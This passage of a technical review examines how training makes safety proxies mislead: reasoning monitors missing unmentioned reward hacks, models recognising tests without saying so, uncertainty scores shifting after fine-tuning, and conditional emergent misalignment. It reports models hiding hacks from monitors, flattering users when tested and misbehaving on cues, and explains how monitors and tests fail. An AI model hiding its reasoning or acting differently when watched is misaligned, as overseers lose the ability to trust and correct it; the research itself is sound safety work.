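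The figures can also be used to estimate roughly how many hacks the model did not mention. Suppose the model hacks 100 times at the start and the 26% rise applies to hacks in general.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Hacks that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning quadruple, while those it does mention fall by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fall by 61%. The model may still mention most of its hacks but in fewer words, or it may no longer discuss shortcuts that it considers but doesn't take. A monitor that judged the meaning of the reasoning would therefore have been less misleading than a word count, though its results would still have moved in the wrong direction.

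Within the final model, mentions remain informative. A monitor that caught every mention and never raised a false alarm would detect 89% of hacks at the start of training and 64% at the end. For a yes-or-no score, the AUROC is

(1 + share of hacks flagged − share of honest solutions flagged) / 2,

so the best possible value falls from 0.94 to 0.82. The inversion is between versions of the model, while the ranking of answers within each version only gets weaker. A new cut-off would not recover the missing hacks, because the reasoning behind them has no mention to detect.

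Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions might become rarer in any long training run, for example because the model's vocabulary drifts or because a hack becomes so routine that it no longer needs discussing. Either change should have reduced mentions in the comparison run too, so Google attributes the fall in mentions to the pressure on the reasoning.

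That mentions stayed constant does not show that the penalty on the model's reasoning also caused the rise in hacking. A model rewarded for results may discover more hacks as training goes on, whether or not its reasoning is penalised. In the notation of the earlier example, the comparison is evidence that the penalty lowered openness, E, but the ordinary reward may have raised harmful conduct, H. An inversion requires both changes, but they can have different causes.

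One small run also can't show how large the effect would be with a weaker penalty, other tasks or a larger model. Repeated runs can differ by chance, and two "comparable" runs may differ in more than the penalty. The features associated with hacking are also a proxy, and could count too many or too few hacks if the style of the hacks changed during training. Still, the direction agrees with Baker and colleagues' result, which came from another developer's model and a deliberate penalty. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

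### Reasoning can become less revealing without a penalty

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward removes only one source of the problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied others by measuring how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. A model that is better at unwritten reasoning can carry out more hacks without writing a plan, and a model with better control over what it writes can more easily leave a plan out.

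Base models that predicted text better also reasoned better without writing, as did models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls measures of reasoning without writing and control over written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more intelligent. This is less reassuring than its finding eight months earlier that models struggle to control their reasoning. Both measures concern what a model could leave out of its written reasoning, so they don't show how often it does.

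Models from different developers also differ in how well they can control their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. A low rate of flagged reasoning may therefore mean less for one developer's model than for another's.

Training might also make reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes rewarding reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. For example, if a model hacks half the time, reasoning that always shows when it hacks carries one bit of information about hacking, while reasoning that looks the same either way carries none. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so training on it can't teach the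 model to evade a particular one.

They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one trained to shorten its reasoning, one trained against a monitor, and one fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved for all three. A possible weakness is that reasoning can be informative without being readable. A model could also earn the reward by using a private code word for each kind of hack, although the monitors' improvement suggests that these models did nothing like this.

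### Stated awareness of being tested

Evaluators also check the reasoning for remarks that the model may be being tested. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness and usually measure it by having a judge model read the reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would (a later section covers tests that models pass only in familiar contexts), so evaluators use a low rate of such remarks as a proxy for whether the test result reflects the model's ordinary behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model stated such awareness so often.

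Researchers disagree about how much a model's remarks about being tested matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Schoen and colleagues found that adding such remarks to the reasoning or removing them changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made the same changes in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Models often refuse more when they mention a test, but a simple comparison exaggerates the effect because the prompts that look most like tests also tend to be ones that models refuse anyway.

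How often a model says it is being tested changes with the stage of training. OLMo-3, a family of open models, is useful for studying this because its developer has released versions from every stage. At the end of pretraining, a base model mentioned a test in only about 1% of its reasoning on 444 prompts from five safety tests. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), fell sharply with direct preference optimization (DPO), and then rose by about half during reinforcement learning.

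The training data explain the rise with SFT. The example answers came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of its answers to a large set of safety prompts mention a possible test, so OLMo-3 learned to imitate these remarks. The cause of the fall with DPO is unclear. On the same prompts, 8% of the preferred answers mention a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Since the DPO loss rewards the gap between preferred and rejected answers, we would expect it to make the remarks more common. DPO acts on whole answers, so it may have favoured some other feature that tends to go with fewer remarks.

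Heidari and colleagues measured the same stages with a different judge and with prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark. The table gives the share of answers with at least weak signs of awareness.

| Stage | OLMo-3, 7 billion parameters | OLMo-3, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

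SFT raised the rate of stated awareness in both models, and the last stage clearly raised it in the larger one. DPO lowered the rate only in the smaller model, whereas on the safety prompts the rate fell sharply in the larger one. The apparent effect of DPO therefore depends on the prompts, the judge or both.

Heidari and colleagues also looked for awareness in the activations. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and used the average difference in activations as a probe. The probe's direction turned by about 44° in the smaller model and 34° in the larger between the base model and SFT. From SFT onwards it turned by less than 4°, even though the rate of stated awareness kept changing. One explanation is that later training changed how readily the models mention a test more than how they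 represent one.

Within a model, however, the probe was poor at predicting which answers would mention a test. In all six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's was below 0.19. Part of the reason is that such remarks are rare. If a share p of answers contain one, even a probe that ranked all of them first would reach a correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). That limit is 0.41 for the larger OLMo-3 model, where 6.1% of answers mention a test, and 0.07 for a Nemotron model, where 0.17% do. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because in four of the six models the probe did no better than random directions. Either the models often recognise tests without mentioning them, or this probe is a poor measure of recognition.

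### What a fall in stated awareness can mean

The rate of stated awareness is the share of tests that a model recognises, multiplied by the share of those in which it mentions the test. The rate can therefore fall because the model recognises fewer tests or because it mentions fewer of the ones it recognises. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Version 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases, and version 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after each interaction, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%.

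The table treats the answers to that later question as the rate of recognition and compares three ways to arrive at 2.3%.

| | Tests recognised | Share of those mentioned | Stated awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 88% | 11.0% |
| If the newer model only recognised fewer tests | 2.6% | 88% | 2.3% |
| If it only mentioned fewer of them | 12.5% | 18% | 2.3% |
| Opus 4.6, going by the later question | 45.5% | 5% | 2.3% |

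A model's test results become more trustworthy if it recognises fewer tests, but if it only mentions fewer of them, the results are as doubtful as before and evaluators have lost a warning sign. In the last row, stated awareness fell by four-fifths while recognition more than tripled, so stated awareness has inverted as a measure of recognition. But a question about evaluations can prompt a model to recognise one, so the answer doesn't establish what the model had recognised while working. Version 4.6 may just be better at answering the question.

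Even when a model mentions being tested fairly often, the same doubt remains about its other answers. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn asks how far evaluators can trust the other 80% of runs when 20% mention a test.

A model's safety scores can also improve without the model saying that it is being tested. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Models that know how evaluations are designed score safer*, trained models on documents about evaluations. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, this knowledge may make models behave more safely in tests even when their reasoning never mentions a test. If so, an evaluator who discarded every answer that mentioned testing would still get an inflated safety score.

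Experiments on two specially built models suggest that training against remarks about testing or deployment in a model's reasoning can have different effects in different models. Hua and colleagues had trained one to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, when it believes it is being evaluated. The other, RogueQwen, flatters users when it suspects a test and otherwise has a drive to preserve itself. Researchers used DPO to remove the remarks from both models' reasoning, without training on the type hints or the flattery.

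| | Stated awareness in tests, before and after | Test behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues' model | 22%, almost 0% | type hints in 14%, then 3% of answers |
| RogueQwen | 99%, 67% | flattery stayed at 86% to 89% after training |

In Hua and colleagues' model, the special behaviour largely disappeared along with the remarks, but RogueQwen went on flattering users, often after reasoning that treated the situation as real. Such reasoning preceded flattery 19% of the time before the training and 69% afterwards. RogueQwen's flattery probably never depended on its reasoning, since an earlier round of training had taught it to flatter with the reasoning switched off. When the researchers switched off the reasoning, RogueQwen still flattered users in nearly every test, whereas the other model's type hints fell to their ordinary rate.

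An evaluator who saw only the reasoning would judge the first model roughly correctly but misjudge the second. Neither model is good evidence of how often ordinary models resemble RogueQwen, because researchers built the behaviour into both. The training also damaged both models somewhat. For example, about 12% of RogueQwen's responses reached the length limit before they were complete.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

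To test whether a tool can detect when a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so, researchers need to know when the model has recognised a test. Asking the model changes the prompt, and labelling every benchmark question as a test doesn't show whether the model noticed. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model that uses a symbol to signal that it has recognised a test.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models, the X100 series, that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The trained model began to use the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The researchers had another model cut those passages from its reasoning, then used SFT and DPO to teach the trained model to reason in the edited way while keeping the sign in its answers. On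 HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of answers with remarks that the request was meant as a test fell from 14% in the original Qwen model to 0.5%.

The sign depends strongly on information about testing. Every prompt in the table identifies the model as an X100, and some also describe the situation.

| Prompts | Sign used, no further information | Told that it is a test | Told that it is not a test |
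|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users' requests) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

But the sign captures only some kinds of recognition. It appeared mostly on prompts that the original Qwen model described as exam questions. It was slightly rarer than elsewhere on prompts where the original model wrote that someone might be testing its limits. During tool use, the model rarely used the sign even when told it was in a test. As a label, the sign is therefore least useful for harmful requests and tool use, which many safety tests involve.

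Donnelly and colleagues used the sign to score three kinds of detector: linear probes; the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce; and the Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. All three read the activations before the sign appeared. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each, measured just before the reasoning starts.

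| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No detector worked on all four sets, and on Triggers none was clearly better than guessing. These values somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because they come from the best of 10 probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 of the oracle. The BBH results are also hard to interpret, since a prompt's opening word, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97.

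One of the weaker probes used the same 16 pairs of prompts as Heidari and colleagues' probe. Its median AUROC was 0.485, which supports the suspicion that their probe is a poor measure of recognition. Yet adding the weaker probe's direction to the activations raised the use of the sign on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the use to 0.2%. The direction can influence whether the model treats a prompt as a test, even though the probe doesn't reliably detect when the model does so.

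The researchers built all the detectors on the original Qwen model and kept them frozen through its three rounds of training, so that no detector could learn what the sign means. The poor results could therefore mean that recognition is hard to read from activations, or that training changed how the model encodes it. Refitting the probes on the trained model might show which explanation is right, but a refit probe could also succeed by predicting the sign without detecting recognition.

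## Why uncertainty scores change meaning after training

An uncertainty score doesn't depend on what a model writes about itself, so leaving something out of the reasoning isn't enough to lower it. But most of these scores are calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, and SFT, DPO and GRPO all work by changing those probabilities. Training can therefore change the score directly, whether or not the model becomes more accurate or safer.

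### What the scores measure

Developers treat low token probability as a sign of a likely error. A model whose training text often names the capital of France will give "Paris" a probability near 1 when asked for the capital. If the training text rarely or never gives the population of a small village, the model will probably give a low probability to whatever number it writes.

The entropy at each position is −Σ p log p, summed over every token in the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33, and complete certainty gives 0. High entropy can indicate an error, but it also occurs where several wordings would be equally good.

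Comparing a model's answers to the same question can catch made-up facts, because a model that invents a date will often invent a different one next time. This method misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

The link between entropy and unsafe answers is less direct. Safety training teaches a model to refuse in stock phrases, so its refusals should have low entropy and its harmful answers higher entropy. This assumes that the model has had such training and still behaves as it was trained to.

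### The prediction-rejection ratio

*Confident in a Confidence Score* judges each score by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how useful the score is for discarding bad answers. Suppose a developer discards answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and notes the average quality of those that remain. The average of these values over all the steps is the area under the curve (AUC). The PRR compares it with the area for discarding at random and for discarding in the best possible order:

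PRR = (AUC for the score − AUC for random order) / (AUC for the best order − AUC for random order).

A score that matches the best order has a PRR of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a PRR of 0. Suppose five answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first and third are wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers among the answers the developer keeps.

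| Answers kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the score | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Random order | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best order | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The PRR is (0.387 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60), or about −0.79. The score is inverted, and a developer who kept only the most confident answer would keep a wrong one.

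But if the five numbers were entropies, the developer should discard the highest first, which gives a PRR of +0.75. A negative PRR can therefore mean that a score is misleading, or only that someone forgot to reverse its sign.

### Supervised fine-tuning and a problem of signs

The study fine-tuned six models on three tasks: translation from English to Afrikaans, question answering and school mathematics. It calculated 12 scores for each combination of model and task, giving 216 cases. After supervised fine-tuning, the PRR was worse in 112 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The paper concludes that fine-tuning changes these scores substantially and in unpredictable directions.

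The near-even split is weak evidence for this, because the researchers didn't reverse the scores for which a higher value means less confidence. According to the paper's appendix, this is why paired scores have mirrored results. The table shows some of these results, including those for BART, a small older model.

| Change in PRR after SFT | Average token probability | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|
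| BART, translation | +0.209 | −0.208 |
| BART, question answering | +0.626 | −0.638 |
| BART, mathematics | −0.467 | +0.467 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | +0.220 | −0.224 |

In each row, the two scores almost certainly improved together or got worse together, but the study counts one improvement and one deterioration.

In the paper's table of changes, five of the scores generally move one way and the other seven move the opposite way. For three of the models, 107 of the 108 changes fit this pattern. If every change in the table fit it, the number of cases that got worse would be between 90 and 126, whatever fine-tuning had done. Even if SFT had improved every score in every model, the study would have counted 126 deteriorations.

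The signs in the paper's tables are also inconsistent. For Gemma-2-9B on question answering, the PRR of average token probability rises by 0.105 in the table of changes but falls from −0.841 to −0.953 in the table of raw values. Many of the changes are clearly large, but their direction is uncertain.

Some of the largest changes may also have little to do with calibration. The researchers note that before SFT the models' outputs were not really attempts at the task, so the models' confidence in them may not have meant much. They therefore also compared the models after one epoch, a single pass through the training data, with the finished models. The PRR got worse in 110 cases, but the change was statistically significant in only two of them.

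### Overconfidence and familiar text

The researchers also followed individual answers from the first epoch to the end of training. They call a change overconfident if the score rose while the answer got worse, and underconfident if the score fell while the answer got better. For average token probability, overconfident changes were more common than underconfident ones in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. In Llama 3.1-8B on question answering, 51% of changes were overconfident and 12% were underconfident. In Flan-T5, underconfident changes were more common on all three tasks.

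For an agreement score, underconfident changes were instead more common, in 14 of the 18 combinations. This score compares answers that the model writes while random parts of its network are switched off. Under the formula in the appendix, the score is higher when the answers differ more. If the researchers used the same formula here, the "underconfident" changes are cases in which the answers agreed more as they improved, which is what should happen with a good score. The result for token probability doesn't have this problem.

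SFT raises the probability of the example answers and tends to raise that of similar text, so overconfidence is a natural result. The study compared each test item with its nearest training example. For BART, confidence was slightly higher on items that resembled the training data in question answering and mathematics, but translation showed no clear link. Familiarity can therefore raise a score without improving the answer, which makes it one of the proxy's other causes in the earlier causal table.

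A test on questions about common misconceptions shows more clearly how useful the scores are, at least for token probability, whose direction is known. After fine-tuning, token probability's AUROC for picking out correct answers fell from 0.69 to 0.55 in Qwen2.5-14B and rose from 0.40 to 0.52 in Gemma-2-9B. None of the six fine-tuned models had an AUROC above 0.64, so token probability would be little help in deciding which answers a person should check.

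### Instruction tuning

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 base models with the versions their developers trained to follow instructions. It measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and gets 60 right, the gap for that group is 0.3. A large error can be a threshold failure, because a score can be too high for every answer and still rank the answers correctly.

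On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, many of the scores were less well calibrated in the instruction-tuned models. Moore and colleagues describe the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral as "actively anti-calibrated" for the probability of the chosen option, though calibration error alone can't show whether the ranking had reversed. When the models answered the same questions in their own words, some scores became better calibrated after tuning. So the effect of training on a score can depend on the answer format.

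The researchers also compared the models' uncertainty with that of older adults who had answered the same questions. They counted people's uncertainty as high when their answers were spread over several options. The base models tended to be more uncertain on the questions where people were more uncertain. This correlation was weaker in the instruction-tuned models for nearly every score, so people's sense of which questions are hard is a poorer guide to when a tuned model is unsure.

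### Reinforcement learning and overconfidence

Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy even when nobody rewards confidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains this as a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of successful attempts, which concentrates the model's probability on fewer outputs. The model then tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes and reinforces a narrower set. Low entropy may then reflect how long the model has trained more than how reliable an answer is.

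The reward can also discourage a model from admitting doubt. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule, a guess sometimes earns a reward, but an admission of uncertainty never does. The models rarely expressed uncertainty before training and continued to express almost none throughout it, so GRPO preserved their overconfidence rather than creating it.

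An obvious remedy is to give admissions of uncertainty a fixed reward, r, between 0 and 1. GRPO reinforces them only if r is above the average reward in the group, which works out as

right answers / wrong answers < r / (1 − r).

With r = 0.5, training makes admissions of uncertainty more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and less likely when right answers outnumber wrong ones. For example, if a model admits uncertainty once and gives seven definite answers, training makes the admission less likely even though two of those seven answers are wrong.

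The experiments match the formula. Llama-3.1-8B did poorly at mathematics, and a reward of 0.5 or more drove its rate of stated uncertainty to 100% during training. Qwen3-8B was much better at mathematics, and its rate stayed near zero. A model that always or never states uncertainty gives no information about which answers to trust.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, UCPO, compares right and wrong answers only with each other and adjusts the reward for uncertainty during training. On the mathematics and reasoning tests, Qwen correctly answered 79.6% of the questions it attempted after UCPO, compared with 75.6% after ordinary GRPO. For Llama the figures were 28.5% and 20.1%, though it declined to answer 39% of the questions. These results describe the models' written responses, not how training changed token probabilities or entropy.

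### Rewarding certainty itself

Some developers use a model's own certainty as the reward so they can train on questions without known answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that such rewards all measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Training on them pushes the model towards giving one output a probability near 1.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards "self-certainty". For a vocabulary of V tokens, the self-certainty at each position is

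−(1/V) × Σ log(V × p),

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all the tokens. It is 0 when they are all equally likely and grows as the model favours some over others. With only two tokens, at 0.9 and 0.1, it would be 0.51. The paper reports that Intuitor made models more accurate without the collapse that other certainty rewards caused.

One of those other rewards was the total log-probability of the answer, which favours short answers because every extra token lowers the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score −1.05, while 100 tokens at 0.95 score −5.13, even though the model was more certain of each token. Training on this reward made answers much shorter, and accuracy dropped sharply. Rewarding low entropy led one model to produce the same character whatever the prompt. Such a model's worthless answers would get nearly perfect scores on token probability, entropy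 and agreement.

Intuitor can fail too. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports using it to train three models, all of which became more accurate at first and then less accurate. In two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, self-certainty increased while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero. The relationship between certainty and accuracy had inverted between earlier and later versions of the same model. A developer who had compared only the early versions would have seen certainty and accuracy rise together and had good reason to continue training.

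Lu and colleagues suspected that the average hides important differences between tokens, since a model can raise it through tokens that were already easy. They tested this by rewarding only some of the tokens in each answer. Rewarding the most certain 10% of tokens raised accuracy quickly, but accuracy later fell substantially. Rewarding the least certain 10% preserved more of the early gain, and accuracy ended at about 60%.

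The paper's own method compares the answers in a group at several levels of certainty and rewards only those that beat at least three-quarters of the others. On all three models, the final version trained this way was more accurate on average than the best version trained with Intuitor. So rewarding certainty doesn't have to lead to an inversion, at least over runs of this length.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions for entropy to be a useful reward. The starting model must give good solutions a reasonable probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that training can break the second condition even if it held at the start.

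### When the confident answers are refusals

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to safety in *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, testing Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL) on four chat models. They first measured the entropy of the models' answers to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. In Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers had an average entropy of 0.48 and harmful ones 1.16, and the other three models had smaller gaps in the same direction. If the entropies are normally distributed, the reported effect sizes correspond to AUROCs of about 0.66 to 0.76, so entropy was only a moderate guide to whether an individual answer was safe, even before training.

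SIRL trains models with GRPO on 15,000 unlabeled prompts, using negative average entropy as the reward. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that two of the models resisted, averaged over 20 kinds of attack.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Reward for low entropy (SIRL) | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Random reward | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Reward for high entropy | 72.1% | 76.3% |

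Entropy fell as resistance rose, and reversing the reward made the models less safe, so entropy and safety are clearly linked in these models. The method has drawbacks if developers push it too far. With a very weak KL penalty, resistance reached 99.7%, but the score on a general reasoning test fell by 5.6 points. Late in training, a model also began to refuse some harmless questions.

The reward contains no information about harm, so the result depends on which answers the model is confident about at the start. Suppose a model writes four answers to a harmful request, three with an entropy of 0.5 and one with 1.2. The average reward is −0.675, so the three confident answers are 0.175 above average and the other is 0.525 below it. Training therefore strengthens refusal if the confident answers are refusals, and compliance if they are harmful. Entropy falls in both cases, so the score improves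 even when the model becomes more dangerous.

All four of Shen and colleagues' models resisted at least 82% of attacks before training, so the experiments don't cover the second case. Reversing the reward doesn't cover it either, because that changes the direction of training but not the starting model. A developer could easily face the second case, for example by applying SIRL to a model after earlier fine-tuning had weakened its refusals.

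### Models that start out complying

The closest evidence comes from test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question many times and training reinforces the answers that match the most common one. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to five small chat models, using a mix of jailbreak prompts and mathematics problems. The table shows how often some of the models gave harmful answers to held-out prompts from the same jailbreak collection.

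| Model and jailbreak collection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, JailbreakV-28k | 22% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WildJailbreak | 36% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama Artifacts | 82% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama Artifacts | 74% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama Artifacts | 90% | 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training reinforces whichever behaviour dominates at the start. The first three rows fit this well, since the same model became safer on prompts it had mostly refused and more harmful on prompts it had mostly obeyed. The fourth row contradicts it, because a model that had complied three-quarters of the time stopped complying altogether.

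The exception may arise because the method counts votes by comparing only the last token of each answer. Refusals tend to end alike, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 16 of 64 answers are refusals with the same ending, and no more than a few of the 48 harmful answers share any one ending, the refusal ending gets the most votes. Training on agreement may therefore favour the most uniform behaviour, even when another behaviour is more common. Consistent with this, when the researchers rewarded only numerical answers, the safety gain from jailbreak prompts disappeared in the smallest model.

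Mixing ordinary, harmless instructions with the mathematics problems had the opposite effect. Harmful answers became more common in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points, with the largest increase in Llama-3.2-3B, from 4% to 20%. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones.

These models became more harmful under a reward for agreement, but Khattar and colleagues didn't report whether the models' answers to harmful requests had become more uniform or more confident, so the result doesn't directly test a safety inversion. No published experiment seems to apply SIRL's reward to a model that complies confidently, or to show an uncertainty score improving as harmful compliance rises. The inversion therefore remains a prediction for safety, although researchers have observed it for accuracy. A direct test would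 be to run SIRL on an abliterated model and measure entropy and compliance at each step.

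## How behavioural tests can pass a model that is still unsafe

Most of the studies so far checked a probe or a score against a behavioural test and treated the test result as the safety property. But a behavioural test is also a proxy, because developers use it to predict how the model will act on untested prompts. Training can improve the answers to tested prompts much more than the answers to untested ones.

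### Emergent misalignment and the eight questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reward hacking.

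The usual test for emergent misalignment asks a model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. Testers collect many answers to each question, and a judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so garbled text doesn't count. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

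Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, examined how much these eight questions can detect. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct in the resulting 104 models, using 3,202 prompts and leaving out any on the same subject as the training data. They expressed each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become:

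(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise in deception from 60% to 72%, for example, counts as 0.12/0.40, or 0.30.

The eight questions were a good guide to the average change across all kinds of misconduct (a rank correlation of 0.84), but much less informative about which kinds had changed. Models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions, although discrimination had risen by 0.18. Models trained on misaligned answers to mathematics problems also scored 0.00, although deception had risen by 0.31. When Domingues and colleagues compared the datasets in pairs, the eight questions and the wider test gave different results for which dataset did more damage in 21% of pairs. Some of these differences may be noise, because each result comes from a single training run and the wider test also relies on judge models.

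### Diluting the bad data

Mixing the harmful data with harmless data is an obvious remedy for emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mix at least three times. They then asked the eight questions, collecting 100 answers to each, with and without a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message). The system prompt told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a text string in the programming language Python. This made the questions look more like the training data, although the prompt didn't mention security or harm.

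| Training data | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, coding format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because the models misbehave only when the prompt contains a cue from the training data. With the cue, they show the same wide range of harmful behaviour as a model trained on insecure code alone, including behaviour outside coding.

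GPT-4o without further training gives no misaligned answers in the coding format. Another model gives misaligned answers a quarter of the time in that format, but the two score almost the same on the standard questions. The standard score therefore does not indicate how they behave in coding contexts, and no cut-off on it would separate the two models.

Training on a larger share of insecure code led to more misaligned answers on average in the coding format, but not on every question. When the user offered to grant the model a single wish, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share and then fell as the share rose further. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three proportions, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. A tester who used only this question would sometimes rank a model trained on more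 insecure code as safer than one trained on less.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, didn't fall. The problem was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

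### Training on good data afterwards

Developers can also train a model on harmless data after the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. After the full 10,000, 0.41% of answers in the coding format were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format. With three models and 800 answers from each, this is about ten misaligned answers with the format and one without. The difference probably isn't chance, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. But the extra training removed nearly all of the misconduct the researchers could find, including the part hidden from tests that don't use the coding format.

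### Presenting the bad conduct as permitted

The third remedy leaves the harmful answers in the training data but changes the prompts so that the answers seem acceptable. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, and these models passed the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues reworded the questions to look like requests for class materials, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, so the new wording alone doesn't explain the result. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

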